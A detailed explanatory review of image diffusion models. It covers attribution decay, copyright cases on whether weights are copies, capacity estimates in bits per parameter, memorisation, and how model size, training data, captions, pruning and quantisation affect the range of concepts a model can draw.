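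### Attribution decay

Most generated pictures aren't copies, but they still depend on the training images. In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, Dai and Gifford (2026) asked how much a picture would change if one image, or one artist's entire work, had never been in the training data. Answering this for an ordinary model means retraining it separately for each image or artist left out.

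Dai and Gifford avoided this with an ensemble of diffusion models, each trained on a different part of the data. At every denoising step, the ensemble averages its members' estimates. To remove a training image, they switch off every member trained on it and generate the picture again from the same starting noise. They had described the method earlier in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024).

The data must be divided so that removing one image doesn't remove another. With four members, each image can go to a different pair:

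| Image | Members that see it |
|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 |
| B | 1 and 3 |
| C | 1 and 4 |
| D | 2 and 3 |
| E | 2 and 4 |
| F | 3 and 4 |

Switching off members 1 and 2 removes image A completely but leaves the other five images, because each of them went to at least one of members 3 and 4. The number of combinations grows quickly as members are added, so 20 members, with each image going to ten of them, would be enough for 184,756 images.

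For a picture y, let y′_i be the version generated without item i, which can be an image, a person or an artist. The measure is the largest change that any single removal causes:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \; d(y,\, y'_i)$$

CR is the counterfactual radius, and d is the distance between two pictures, measured either by their colour values or with CLIP. A small CR means the picture doesn't depend much on any one item.

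Dai and Gifford trained 24 ensembles on between 256 and 162,770 images of digits, clothing, objects, faces or paintings. The average CR fell roughly as a power law as the dataset grew, a decline they call attribution decay. The power law fitted colour distances better (R² = 0.85) than CLIP distances (R² = 0.59). The CR also fell with dataset size when they treated all of one artist's works, or all photographs of one person, as a single item. With 1,336 paintings in the training set, removing Robert Campin's work changed one generated picture considerably. With 50,000, removing all of Thomas Jones's work left another nearly the same, even though the closest training image was one of Jones's landscapes.

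The decline could occur because one image is a smaller share of a larger dataset. To keep the share removed constant, the researchers divided sets of handwritten digits into 96 groups and removed one group at a time. The CR still fell as the number of images increased. They conjecture that large datasets repeat the same useful features many times, so no single source is essential. This fits the view that a style in the weights comes from many pictures rather than from any one.

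Ordinary single models played only a small part in the study. Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 of them from scratch on 256 or 1,024 handwritten digits, leaving out a different image each time, and found the same decline. They repeated this check on small pictures of clothing. They could not apply the switching-off method to a model such as Stable Diffusion, because all its weights were trained on all the images. Their largest dataset was also thousands of times smaller than the billion or so images used to train some commercial models. Their conclusion that attribution is "practically impossible" for current generators is therefore an extrapolation.

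An unattributable picture can also be a copy. If a portrait occurs a hundred times in the training data and each occurrence counts as a separate item, removing one leaves 99 others, and the model will still produce the portrait. The generated portrait's CR would be close to zero even though its source would be obvious. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that large models can still produce near-copies and that removing duplicates might make pictures easier to attribute. Their method also removes only one item at a time, so it doesn't rule out attributing a picture to a group of artists.

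Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributability could help a developer deny having had access to a work, which is one element of a copyright claim. A court might not agree, since a developer who trained on the work did have access to it. In *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, Dai told Yavuz (2026) he finds it ironic that "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is". Yavuz doubts that an argument excusing copying on a large enough scale will persuade many people.

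### Whether the weights are a copy in law

The legal dispute about storage concerns memorised works. A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann argue in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025) that a work a model has memorised is in the model, even though no one can find it as a separate file. On this view, an output that reproduces the work reveals a copy that was already in the weights.

Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, predict that courts will apply a more practical test, finding that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract in outputs. They consider this the most likely result under current law, but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley discloses that he has represented defendants in such cases, including Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion.

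A pruned image model would be a difficult case for this test. After pruning with NeMo, most captions no longer produce the memorised photograph, so an ordinary user would not come across it. Someone with the weights and some expertise could still recover it, and a court would have to decide whether doing so is straightforward.

Two European courts reached opposite results within a week in November 2025. In the English case, which concerned Stable Diffusion, the photo agency Getty Images dropped its claim about the training itself because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It argued instead that the weights were an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported, because making them would have infringed Getty's copyright if it had happened in the UK (Adde, 2026, *Getty Images v Stability AI*).

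The High Court rejected this on 4 November. It accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an "article" under the law, and that training had exposed the weights to infringing copies. But according to Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025), the court found that the weights had never stored the visual information in Getty's works, only patterns and features learned from them.

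The ruling doesn't settle how the law would treat a photograph that the model does reproduce. In the passages that Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) quotes, the judge describes the dispute as one about an article that never contains or stores the copies used to make it. That premise is open to challenge for the roughly one hundred images that Nasr and colleagues recovered from version 1.4.

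In the German case, GEMA v OpenAI, a regional court in Munich found at first instance on 11 November that ChatGPT incorporated copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. The two decisions disagree less about technology than it might seem, because the German court had outputs that reproduced the works, while the English court proceeded on the basis that the model did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs. Both results would fit the test that Lemley and Cooper predict, although the English judge reasoned from what the weights store, not from how easily someone could extract it. Lemley and Cooper report that US courts have not yet decided whether a model is itself a copy, though some have dismissed claims that a model automatically infringes because it was trained on protected works.

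The English decision may be overturned. In December 2025 the High Court allowed Getty to appeal, and Tobitt (2025) reports Getty's argument that an "infringing copy" need not involve an actual copy. According to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, the Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in 2026. Even if Getty wins, the ruling might have limited effect. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that Stability AI imports weights into the UK only when users download the model. Its web service runs on servers abroad, so the company could presumably keep offering the same model through it.

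## How much information a checkpoint can hold

A checkpoint's size limits how much information it can hold. Researchers have recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but they could not have recovered every training image, because the file is far too small to contain them all. Researchers have measured how close language models come to this limit, but there is no equivalent figure for image generators, and a measurement in bits does not translate directly into a number of concepts.

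### File size and numerical precision

The size of a checkpoint is roughly the number of parameters times the bytes used for each. At 32 bits, or four bytes, Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up

$$1.066 \times 10^9 \times 4 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.27 \text{ GB}$$

Hugging Face's *v1-5 / v1-5-pruned-emaonly.safetensors*, a download page for the model, lists exactly this size. At 16 bits per parameter, the same weights take 2.13 GB. Files for ControlNet, an add-on that lets users guide a picture with an outline or a pose, also shrink by about half. ComfyUI Wiki's *Stable Diffusion 1.5* lists about 1.45 GB for the original files and 723 MB for the 16-bit versions.

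Halving the precision of the weights from 32 bits to 16 doesn't halve the range of concepts a network can depict, because the rounding errors rarely make a visible difference to a picture. In the usual 16-bit format, for example, a weight of 0.12345678 becomes about 0.12347. Coarser rounding can do more damage, as the next section describes.

A file can also be larger because it contains a second copy of the weights. During training, developers often keep a running average of the weights, which tends to give better pictures than the latest values. Hugging Face offers both the averaged and unaveraged U-Net weights for version 1.5. Storing both copies at 32 bits would add 3.4 GB, for a total of about 7.7 GB, without changing what the model draws. A checkpoint meant for resuming training may be larger still, because common training algorithms store two more numbers for every weight.

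Some downloads bundle the text encoder and autoencoder with the denoiser, while others require loading them separately. At 16 bits, the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes up 1.7 GB by itself. Bundling makes a bigger difference for MOSS-Image, whose 5-billion-parameter generator takes up 10 GB without its text encoder and 28 GB with it. File size is therefore a poor way to compare the range of visual concepts two models can produce, unless both files contain the same parts at the same precision.

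### Six bits per training image

A file of B bits can be in at most 2^B different states, so it can't hold more than B bits of information about anything. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, express this limit for a training set of n independently drawn examples as

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{mem}(x_i) \;\le\; \text{mem}(X) \;\le\; H(\hat\Theta)$$

Here mem(x_i) is the information the trained model retains about example i beyond what general knowledge of such data would supply, and mem(X) is the same quantity for the whole dataset. H is the information content of the trained weights. It can't exceed the number of parameters times the bits per parameter.

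The U-Net has 859.5 million parameters, or 13.75 billion bits at 16 bits each. The largest dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, LAION-2B-en, has about 2.3 billion captioned images:

$$\frac{859.5 \times 10^6 \times 16}{2.3 \times 10^9} \approx 6 \text{ bits per image}$$

Six bits are enough to pick one of 64 options. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* counts only 160 million training images for version 1.4, which would raise the average to 86 bits, or about 11 bytes, per image.

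A copy of an image needs far more than the six bits per image that the U-Net has. The latent for one image has 16,384 numbers, or 262,144 bits at 16 bits each. Storing the latents of all 2.3 billion images this way would take about 44,000 times as many bits as the U-Net has. More efficient compression would shrink the latents, but not to six bits each.

The average number of bits per image can't show whether the weights contain an exact copy of a particular photograph, because a network can use thousands of bits on one image and almost none on another. The latents of the 109 images that researchers recovered from version 1.4 would take up 0.2% of the U-Net's bits. The U-Net could hold about 52,000 such latents if it stored nothing else.

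The model could also have learned more than six bits from each painting by Van Gogh. Hundreds of pictures may show the same kind of brushstroke, and the network has to store that regularity only once.

### Two bits of knowledge per parameter

A 16-bit weight may hold fewer than 16 useful bits. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much factual knowledge language models store by training them on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. Because they drew each fact at random from a known list, they could calculate how many bits it contained.

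| Fact | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.0 |
| University | 300 | 8.2 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.0 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.6 |
| Main subject studied | 100 | 6.6 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.0 |
| City of work | fixed by the employer | 0 |

Each person's biography contains about 48 bits of information, plus a few for the name. Allen-Zhu and Li used each trained model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it had stored. GPT-2 models of many sizes and shapes reached about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times in training. At that rate, a model with 100 million parameters could store the biographies of nearly 4 million people.

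With 100 presentations per fact, the figure fell to 1 bit. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge at 100 presentations. If image generators behave similarly, their weights may store far less about a rare artist, whose name appears among millions of unrelated captions, than the network's capacity would allow.

Models without MLP layers also came close to 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 presentations, which shows that attention layers can store facts about as densely as MLPs. The claim that MLPs are a network's memory therefore can't be based on attention layers lacking capacity. The result doesn't show where an ordinary model with both kinds of layer keeps its facts.

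### Measuring capacity with random text

Morris and colleagues used data with no patterns to learn. They trained small GPT-style models on sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token then contains log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a sequence contains 704. For N sequences, the amount memorised is

$$\text{mem} = 704\,N - \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log_2 p(x_i)$$

where p(x_i) is the probability that the trained model gives to sequence i. The sum is the length of the shortest code for the data that someone could make with the model's help. A model that has learned nothing saves no bits, while one that predicts a sequence perfectly saves all 704.

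As the researchers added sequences, the total amount memorised rose and then levelled off. They took each model's highest total as its capacity. Across models with about 100,000 to 20 million parameters, capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. One model with 6.86 million parameters memorised 25.1 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences.

Training at 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average amount stored only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Most of the extra bits evidently store nothing about the data, which fits the experience that 16-bit image checkpoints produce the same concepts as 32-bit ones.

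Measured capacity varies with the task and training. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter for language models, but other tests have given lower values.

| Study | What the network had to store | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | random tokens | 3.6 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | facts about invented people | 2 |
| *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* | random tokens, in a small update to a finished model | 2.00 |
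| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | random labels | 0.78 |

The low figure in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) came from a test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues, so the kind of data and the training affect the result as well as the method. The adapter result in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) may be too low, because the largest dataset gave the highest reading. The range in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) is based mainly on the two studies at the top of the table.

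If the U-Net of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could store 0.78 to 3.6 bits per parameter, it would hold 0.7 to 3.1 billion bits in total, or 0.3 to 1.3 bits for each of 2.3 billion images. These figures are only an extrapolation from language models.

### Capacity measured in copied images

No one appears to have published a comparable figure in bits per parameter for a diffusion model. The nearest measurements count how many images a network can copy. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) used CIFAR-10 photographs at three resolutions to find the largest training set at which at least 90% of a model's pictures were copies of training images. The last column multiplies the number of images by their uncompressed size.

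| Resolution | Images memorised | Uncompressed bits per image | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | about 1,000 | 24,576 | 25 million |
| 16 × 16 | just over 4,000 | 6,144 | 25 million |
| 8 × 8 | about 8,000 | 1,536 | 12 million |

The top two rows have equal totals, as we would expect if the network could store a fixed number of bits, but the total for the smallest images is half as large. Uncompressed size is also a poor measure of what the network stores, because neighbouring pixels are similar and a picture can pass the test without matching the original exactly.

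The shape of the network also affected how much it memorised. A wide U-Net with 219 million parameters memorised about 5,000 images at full resolution, or 0.56 uncompressed bits per parameter. A deep, narrow one with 138 million parameters memorised between 1,000 and 2,000 images, or at most 0.36 bits per parameter.

These counts probably underestimate capacity. When Gu and colleagues trained a model on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, none of the generated images were copies. When they added random labels, more than 65% were. The labels contained no information about the images, so the network must have had room for many more images than it normally copied. The labels may have helped by dividing the images into small groups that the model could tell apart. Marion and Wu also say that standard networks have the capacity to memorise their training data.

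Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*. They estimated the training-set size around which copying stops. For ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, this threshold rose from 350 images in a U-Net with 6.7 million parameters to 836 in one with 83 million. The larger network had 12 times as many parameters, but its threshold was only 2.4 times as high. The threshold should have grown in proportion to the number of parameters if each parameter held a fixed number of bits and copying stopped only when the weights were full.

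In *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Buchanan and Pai (2025) offer a different explanation of when copying starts. They compare the training loss of a model that generalises fully with that of a model too small to memorise all its training data. Above a certain size, the partly memorising model has the lower loss, and in their experiments, trained networks switched to copying near the predicted size. On this account, a network starts copying when doing so gives a lower training loss, which need not be when it runs out of space.

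Pai and colleagues also report model information, which measures how much a generated picture reveals about which of several models, trained on different images, produced it. This differs from the capacity of the weights, though the two are easy to confuse. The estimated maximum of model information fell from about 94,000 to 66,000 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) as the networks grew, whereas capacity should rise.

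Researchers could adapt the random-text experiment by training a diffusion model on images of random pixels. Each 32 by 32 image would contain exactly 24,576 bits, and researchers can estimate code length with a diffusion model. But convolutional networks are suited to smooth, natural images, so their capacity for noise might not predict their capacity for natural images.

### Why bits don't convert into concepts

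Even knowing a checkpoint's exact capacity would not be enough to work out how many concepts it holds, because some concepts take more information than others. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a passport number contains more information than a person's gender, though each is a single fact. A flag with two plain stripes likewise takes much less information than a recognisable face.

The amount of information a concept requires also depends on what else the network has learned. A model that can draw horses and stripes needs little more to draw a zebra. Fine-tuning experiments give widely different estimates. Textual inversion represents a new subject with 768 numbers, while weights2weights uses about 100,000 for a person. At 16 bits per number, a U-Net with a capacity of 2 bits per parameter would have room for 140,000 concepts based on textual inversion and about 1,100 based on weights2weights.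 Neither figure is meaningful, because both methods add a subject to a model that can already draw dogs or faces.

Concepts also combine. A model that has learned 100 animals, 100 materials and 100 styles can in principle respond to a million combinations, such as a glass owl in the style of Van Gogh. The number of concepts is therefore 300 or a million, depending on whether one counts the parts or the combinations.

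### Possible ways to count

The number of categories a model can draw recognisably depends on how finely someone divides them. CIFAR-10 has one class for dogs, while ImageNet has 123. Using ImageNet's classes would therefore multiply a count of dog categories by more than a hundred. But when Gu and colleagues mixed ImageNet's dogs into CIFAR-10's, the number of images a model could memorise, another measure of capacity, fell only slightly.

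Artists' styles are also hard to count, even though artists' names seem more definite and researchers already have lists of over a thousand. A model generates a picture for any name, including an invented one, so the picture alone isn't evidence that the model has learned the artist's style. The count then depends on how closely the picture must resemble the artist's work. As the experiments on PixArt-α showed, a small change in a similarity threshold can greatly change how many styles meet it.

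Sparse autoencoders find features in the activations, so they appear not to need a list of names, but researchers choose the number of features before training. A larger autoencoder may split a feature for dogs into features for different breeds. Separate autoencoders for different layers may also each find a feature for palm trees, so adding up their features would count the same concept more than once.

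A test could instead measure how many names lead to distinguishable pictures. Researchers would generate pictures for a list of artists, ask a judge to identify the artist from each picture, and calculate the information I that the judge's answers give about the names. The effective number of styles is then

$$N_{\text{eff}} = 2^{I}$$

With 1,000 equally common names and a perfect judge, I is about 10 bits and the effective number is 1,000. If the model's images of the artists' work fall into 50 look-alike groups of 20 artists each, and the judge can identify only the group, I falls to 5.6 bits and the effective number to 50. This measure would distinguish a model that can imitate 1,000 individual painters from one that can produce only 50 general styles, but it would cover only the names on the list and the differences the judge can detect.

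## How model size affects the range of concepts a model can draw

Larger image generators usually follow prompts better than smaller ones trained on the same data, but they can't necessarily draw more concepts. A model could get much better at drawing "two cats on a red sofa" without learning any new animals or painters, and most scaling studies test only ordinary prompts. The range of concepts a model can draw seems to depend at least as much on its training data as on its size, especially on how many pictures of a concept the data contains and whether their captions name it.

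### Training different sizes on the same data

Released models differ in their data, text encoders and architecture, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Li, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability of Diffusion-based Text-to-Image Generation*, avoided this problem by training U-Nets with 0.4 to 4 billion parameters on the same 250 million captioned images, with the same text encoder and autoencoder. Their main score, TIFA, measures how well an image follows its prompt. A language model writes questions about each prompt in advance, another model answers them from the image, and the score is the share of correct answers.

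SDXL's U-Net, with 2.4 billion parameters, scored 0.84 on TIFA, clearly higher than three other U-Nets with 0.9 to 2.2 billion. Size explained only part of the difference. A version of SDXL's U-Net slimmed to 0.4 billion parameters beat Stable Diffusion 2's U-Net, which has twice as many, and a version with 1.3 billion came close to the full one. The largest network in the study, with 4.1 billion, scored only slightly higher than SDXL's full U-Net.

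Li and colleagues summarised the best results at each scale with two formulas for the TIFA score S:

$$S = 0.77\,N^{0.11}, \qquad S = 0.64\,D^{0.03}$$

Here N is the number of parameters in billions, and D is the number of image-noun pairs in millions, each made up of a training image and one noun from its captions. (The paper gives N in millions, but that would produce scores above 1.) Doubling the parameters raises the predicted score by 8%, and doubling the data raises it by 2%. The first formula can't hold for much larger models, since it predicts a perfect score at about 11 billion parameters.

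Design matters for transformers too. In *Efficient Scaling of Diffusion Transformers for Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), U-ViT, a transformer with 2.3 billion parameters, matched SDXL's U-Net on TIFA and on ImageReward, which estimates how much people would like a picture. LargeDiT, another transformer, needed 4.4 billion parameters to come close to the U-Net with 1.3 billion.

*Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* shows more clearly what improves with size. Its Stable Diffusion 3 experiments used GenEval to compare versions of one architecture trained at several depths. GenEval checks whether the objects in a picture, and their number, colours and positions, match the prompt.

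| Transformer blocks | One object | Two objects | Counting | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 24 (2 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.62 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 38 (8 billion parameters) | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.68 |

GenEval's single-object scores come closest to measuring range, and they hardly change with model size. Stable Diffusion 1.5, with about a tenth as many parameters as the largest model, also scored 0.97. The larger models mainly got better at combining objects that all of the models could draw. But GenEval tests everyday objects, so these scores don't show whether larger models can draw more of the rare ones, such as an okapi.

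### Adding parameters or adding pictures

A larger network needs more computation for every training picture, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger model and more data. In *Abra*, Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion transformers with 60 million to 2 billion parameters to find the best balance. For a given amount of computation, the loss was lowest when a model processed about 200 image tokens per parameter, ten times the usual figure for language models. A 512 by 512 pixel picture has 1,024 tokens in these models, so a network with 2 billion parameters would have to process about 390 million pictures to reach that ratio.

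For the same total computation, training too large a model on too little data raised the loss far more than training a smaller model on extra data. A smaller model trained on twice the recommended amount of data per parameter had a loss less than 0.5% higher. An earlier study by Liang and colleagues (2024) had advised developers to increase model size faster than data. Chickering and colleagues argue that this would leave the largest models undertrained, and they base their own advice on experiments with at least ten times as much computation.

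The best balance between data and parameters also depended on the score. The ideal amount of data grew faster than the ideal number of parameters for FID, which measures image quality, but more slowly for the CLIP score, which reflects how well a model follows prompts. The best balance might be different again for a score that measured the range of concepts a model can draw.

One of their experiments comes closer to measuring range. They trained linear classifiers to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 classes from the networks' activations, and accuracy rose predictably with the computation used to train the networks. This suggests that more training computation helps a network distinguish kinds of object internally. But the researchers supplied the pictures, and recognising a tench in a photograph doesn't show that the model can draw one from its name.

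Many scaling studies rely on the loss alone, which is even less informative about rare concepts. *DyLoMo-DiT* (2026) compares three mixture-of-experts models. After only 6,000 training steps, the loss on held-out images was 2.6% lower with 15.48 billion total parameters than with 2.87 billion, and a further 1.1% lower with 34.73 billion. Even after full training, a concept that appears in one image in a million would contribute roughly a millionth of the average loss, so a model could learn or lose it without visibly changing the loss.

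Some experiments fix the range of concepts in advance. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* reports that transformers using more computation per denoising step had a lower FID, whether the extra computation came from a larger network or from dividing the image into more tokens. Each model drew whichever ImageNet class was requested, so a larger model could draw the classes better but had no others to learn.

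### Larger text encoders

The text encoder could also limit a model's range, because it has to pass a concept's name to the denoiser in a usable form. *Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (2022), which introduced Imagen, compared the effects of enlarging the text encoder and the denoiser, a U-Net. It tested T5 encoders up to T5-XXL, which has 4.6 billion parameters, with a 300-million-parameter U-Net, and also tested U-Nets with 300 million to 2 billion parameters. Enlarging the encoder improved the CLIP score and FID more than enlarging the U-Net did. These metrics measure prompt-following and image quality, not the range of concepts a model can draw.

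In the same paper, the researchers also trained two denoisers with a billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and one with the much smaller CLIP encoder, and showed people pictures made from about 200 difficult prompts. People more often chose the T5-XXL pictures as the better match in all eleven categories of prompt, including one of rare words such as "octothorpe", a name for the # sign. T5-XXL may have learned from text what an octothorpe is, while both denoisers could already draw a #. If so, a better encoder would increase the number of names a model responds to, but not the range of things it can draw. T5 and CLIP were also trained differently, so size may not be the only reason for the preference.

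Newer denoisers seem to rely less on large encoders. Stable Diffusion 3 uses T5-XXL together with two CLIP encoders. In its developers' tests, people preferred pictures made without T5 to those made with it in 50% of comparisons for appearance, 46% for prompt-following and 38% for written text. Spingarn and colleagues had similar success with simplified encodings, but they left out rare and misspelled words because the models often failed on them even with the normal encoding. Their results therefore don't show whether a small encoder would be enough for unusual names.

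### How often a concept appears in the training data

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied individual concepts instead of average scores. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test data and counted how often each occurred in five training datasets. An image counted only if its caption contained the concept's name and an image-tagging network also found the concept in the picture. Performance P rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of this frequency f:

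$$P \approx a + b\,\log_{10} f$$

Every tenfold increase in the number of pictures therefore adds about the same amount, b. If going from 100 pictures to 1,000 improves recognition of a concept by five percentage points, the next five points require 10,000 pictures, and the five after that require 100,000.

The evidence is strongest for CLIP models, which recognise images rather than draw them. For these models, the relationship held after the researchers removed the 50 million training images most similar to the test data, and in an experiment with artificial data. They also tested 24 image generators with 0.4 to 4.3 billion parameters, but their main results for these use a score for how attractive the pictures look, which may have little to do with whether they show the requested concept. CLIP scores and human ratings followed similar trends.

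Most concepts were rare in all five datasets, and largely the same concepts were rare in each. Collecting more pictures from the web may therefore add many more pictures of cats but only a few more of the concepts a model draws badly. The overlap between datasets could also mean that models from different companies draw many of the same concepts badly.

How many pictures are enough? Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, estimated the number for faces and artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.5 and 2.1. Finding the answer for one person or artist directly would mean training the model again and again with different numbers of their pictures, at an estimated cost of 10 million dollars. They compared many people and artists within each existing model instead:

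1. Choose 400 names from each of four groups (celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists), from very rare to very common in the training data.
2. Find the training images whose captions contain each name, and use an image network to remove those that don't show the person or style. On average, only 60% did.
3. Generate 1,000 pictures for each name and measure how similar they are to the training images.
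4. Sort the names by their number of training images, and use an algorithm to find where the similarity changes abruptly.

The change came at 200 to 600 images, depending on the model and the group. In a dataset of 2.3 billion images, that is between one in 12 million and one in 4 million. Van Gogh, with about 213,000 images, is far above this range.

The method assumes that all faces, or all styles, are about equally easy to learn. Verma and colleagues report a check that supports this assumption, but flat areas of colour may well take fewer examples to learn than Rembrandt's lighting. The formula above also describes a gradual trend, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold. An algorithm that looks for an abrupt change may place a threshold on a curve that rises steadily.

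A model can learn a face from fewer pictures than the threshold. DreamBooth needs only a few photographs, but the model trains on them hundreds of times in a row. During ordinary training, a rare person's pictures are scattered among billions of others, and later training may partly undo what the model learned from each one.

All three Stable Diffusion models have U-Nets of about the same size, so the study can't show whether a larger network would need fewer pictures to learn a concept. The *Abra* models would be better for testing this, because they differ more than thirtyfold in size and were trained on the same dataset. Researchers could count how often each artist or landmark appears in the dataset, then find the count at which each size of model begins to draw them recognisably. If larger models can draw a wider range of concepts, this count should be lower for them.

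### Captions and filters that remove concepts

A model can learn a name from a picture only if the caption contains that name. Suppose a dataset has a thousand paintings by Monet, and its developers replace every caption with an automatic description such as "a bridge over a pond with water lilies". The model may still learn how the paintings look, but it won't learn from them to connect that look with the word "Monet", and neither would a model with ten times as many parameters.

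The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 took this risk into account. They used a vision-language model to write detailed new captions but kept the original caption half the time, because the new ones could make the model forget concepts that the captioning model didn't know. They compared the mixture with using only original captions:

| GenEval category | Original captions | Half new captions |
|---|---|---|
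| One object | 95.0% | 93.8% |
| Two objects | 41.4% | 52.5% |
| Position | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Colours | 71.5% | 68.1% |
| Overall | 43.3% | 49.8% |

The new captions helped most with arrangements of objects, which people seldom describe when they write captions. Scores for single objects and colours fell slightly. The test doesn't include artists, landmarks or rare animals, so it can't show whether the mixture preserved the model's ability to draw them.

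Filters can remove a concept altogether. Li and colleagues began with a billion images from the web and removed those that were small, duplicated, sexual or unattractive, which left 250 million. The number of different nouns in the captions fell from 3.9 million to 1.2 million. Some of the lost nouns were probably misspellings and usernames, but the researchers acknowledge that the filters also removed rare content. Yet a model trained on the filtered images had about the same TIFA score as one trained on all of them. TIFA evidently can't detect a large loss of vocabulary, so the higher TIFA scores of larger models are weak evidence that they can draw a wider range of concepts.

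Adding automatic captions to the filtered dataset raised the number of nouns per image from 7.0 to 12.8, but the number of different nouns only from 1.2 to 1.3 million. The TIFA score rose from 0.810 to 0.835. Most of the added nouns must have already appeared elsewhere in the captions, so the model trained on more examples of familiar concepts. In a second dataset, automatic captions raised the number of different nouns from 680,000 to 1.1 million. Their effect on vocabulary therefore depends on how varied the original captions were.

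Removing duplicates reduces how often a model copies its training images, but it can also leave too few examples for the model to learn a concept. If a little-known politician appears in 500 training images and 450 of them are the same press photograph, only 51 images remain. The model might have learned one pose from the original 500, but it may not learn the face at all from the remaining 51.

### Removing blocks and rounding weights

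Shrinking a finished model is another way to test whether range depends on size. *BK-SDM* (2023) presents a smaller version of Stable Diffusion, made by removing whole blocks from the U-Net and retraining the rest. *SnapFusion* also describes a search for removable parts of a U-Net, based on the change in CLIP score and the time saved. A block that matters only for rare concepts would look expendable by this measure, because the average score would hardly change without it.

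The number of weights removed from a model poorly predicts how much range it loses. *FocusDiT* kept its average quality without eight of its MLPs, whereas the far smaller cut in *ConceptPrune* removed a model's ability to draw an object.

Suppose a test gives equal weight to 1,000 concepts, all of which the original model can draw, and a smaller version can no longer draw 20 of them at all. The average success rate falls from 100% to 98%, which could easily be mistaken for a slight loss of quality. If the test instead uses captions of everyday photographs, the 20 lost concepts may not appear in it, and the score may not fall.

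Rare concepts may be the first to disappear when a model is made smaller. Toy models of superposition tended to represent frequent features better than rare ones. Retraining after removing blocks may widen the gap, because it can only restore concepts that appear in the retraining data. The same applies to distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. If none of the distillation prompts mentions an okapi, the small model is not directly trained to draw one.

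Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores each with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 different values. A group of weights between −0.8 and 0.7 could use the values −0.8, −0.7 and so on, so that 0.123 becomes 0.1 and 0.04 becomes 0. If the same group contains one weight of 7, the 16 values must cover a range ten times as wide, in steps of 1, and both small weights become 0. SVDQuant limits this damage by storing a small low-rank part of each matrix, which can absorb the extreme values, at 16 bits and rounding only the remainder to 4 bits.

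Storing the 6.15 billion parameters of Z-Image at 4 bits per weight instead of 16 would reduce their size from 12.3 GB to about 3.1 GB. The number of concepts the model can draw need not fall in proportion, because networks seem to use far fewer than 16 bits per weight to store what they learn. Rounding the weights adds small errors throughout the network. These errors may matter most for concepts whose signal is already weak, or they may blur fine detail about equally in every picture.

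No one appears to have broken down the losses from pruning or quantisation by how common each concept was in the training data. The lists that Verma and colleagues compiled would make this fairly easy for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Researchers could generate pictures for all 400 names in a group before and after shrinking the model, then compare the loss of likeness for rare and common names. If rare names lost much more, the range of concepts a model can draw would depend on its size even where average scores didn't change.

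### The sizes of current open models

The table gives approximate sizes for some open models released in 2025 and 2026.

| Model | Image network | Text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Image | 5 billion | 9 billion |
| Z-Image | 6.15 billion | 4 billion |
| Qwen-Image | 20 billion | 7 billion |
| FLUX.2 dev | 32 billion | 24 billion |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 80 billion, with 13 billion active per token | part of the same network |

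The ranking of models by size depends on which parameters one counts. HunyuanImage 3.0 has the most parameters in total, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of them for each token, and both FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image use more per token. The experts that are inactive for one token still affect the range of concepts the model can draw, because another token may use them. MOSS-Image is smaller than Z-Image unless one counts MOSS-Image's text encoder.

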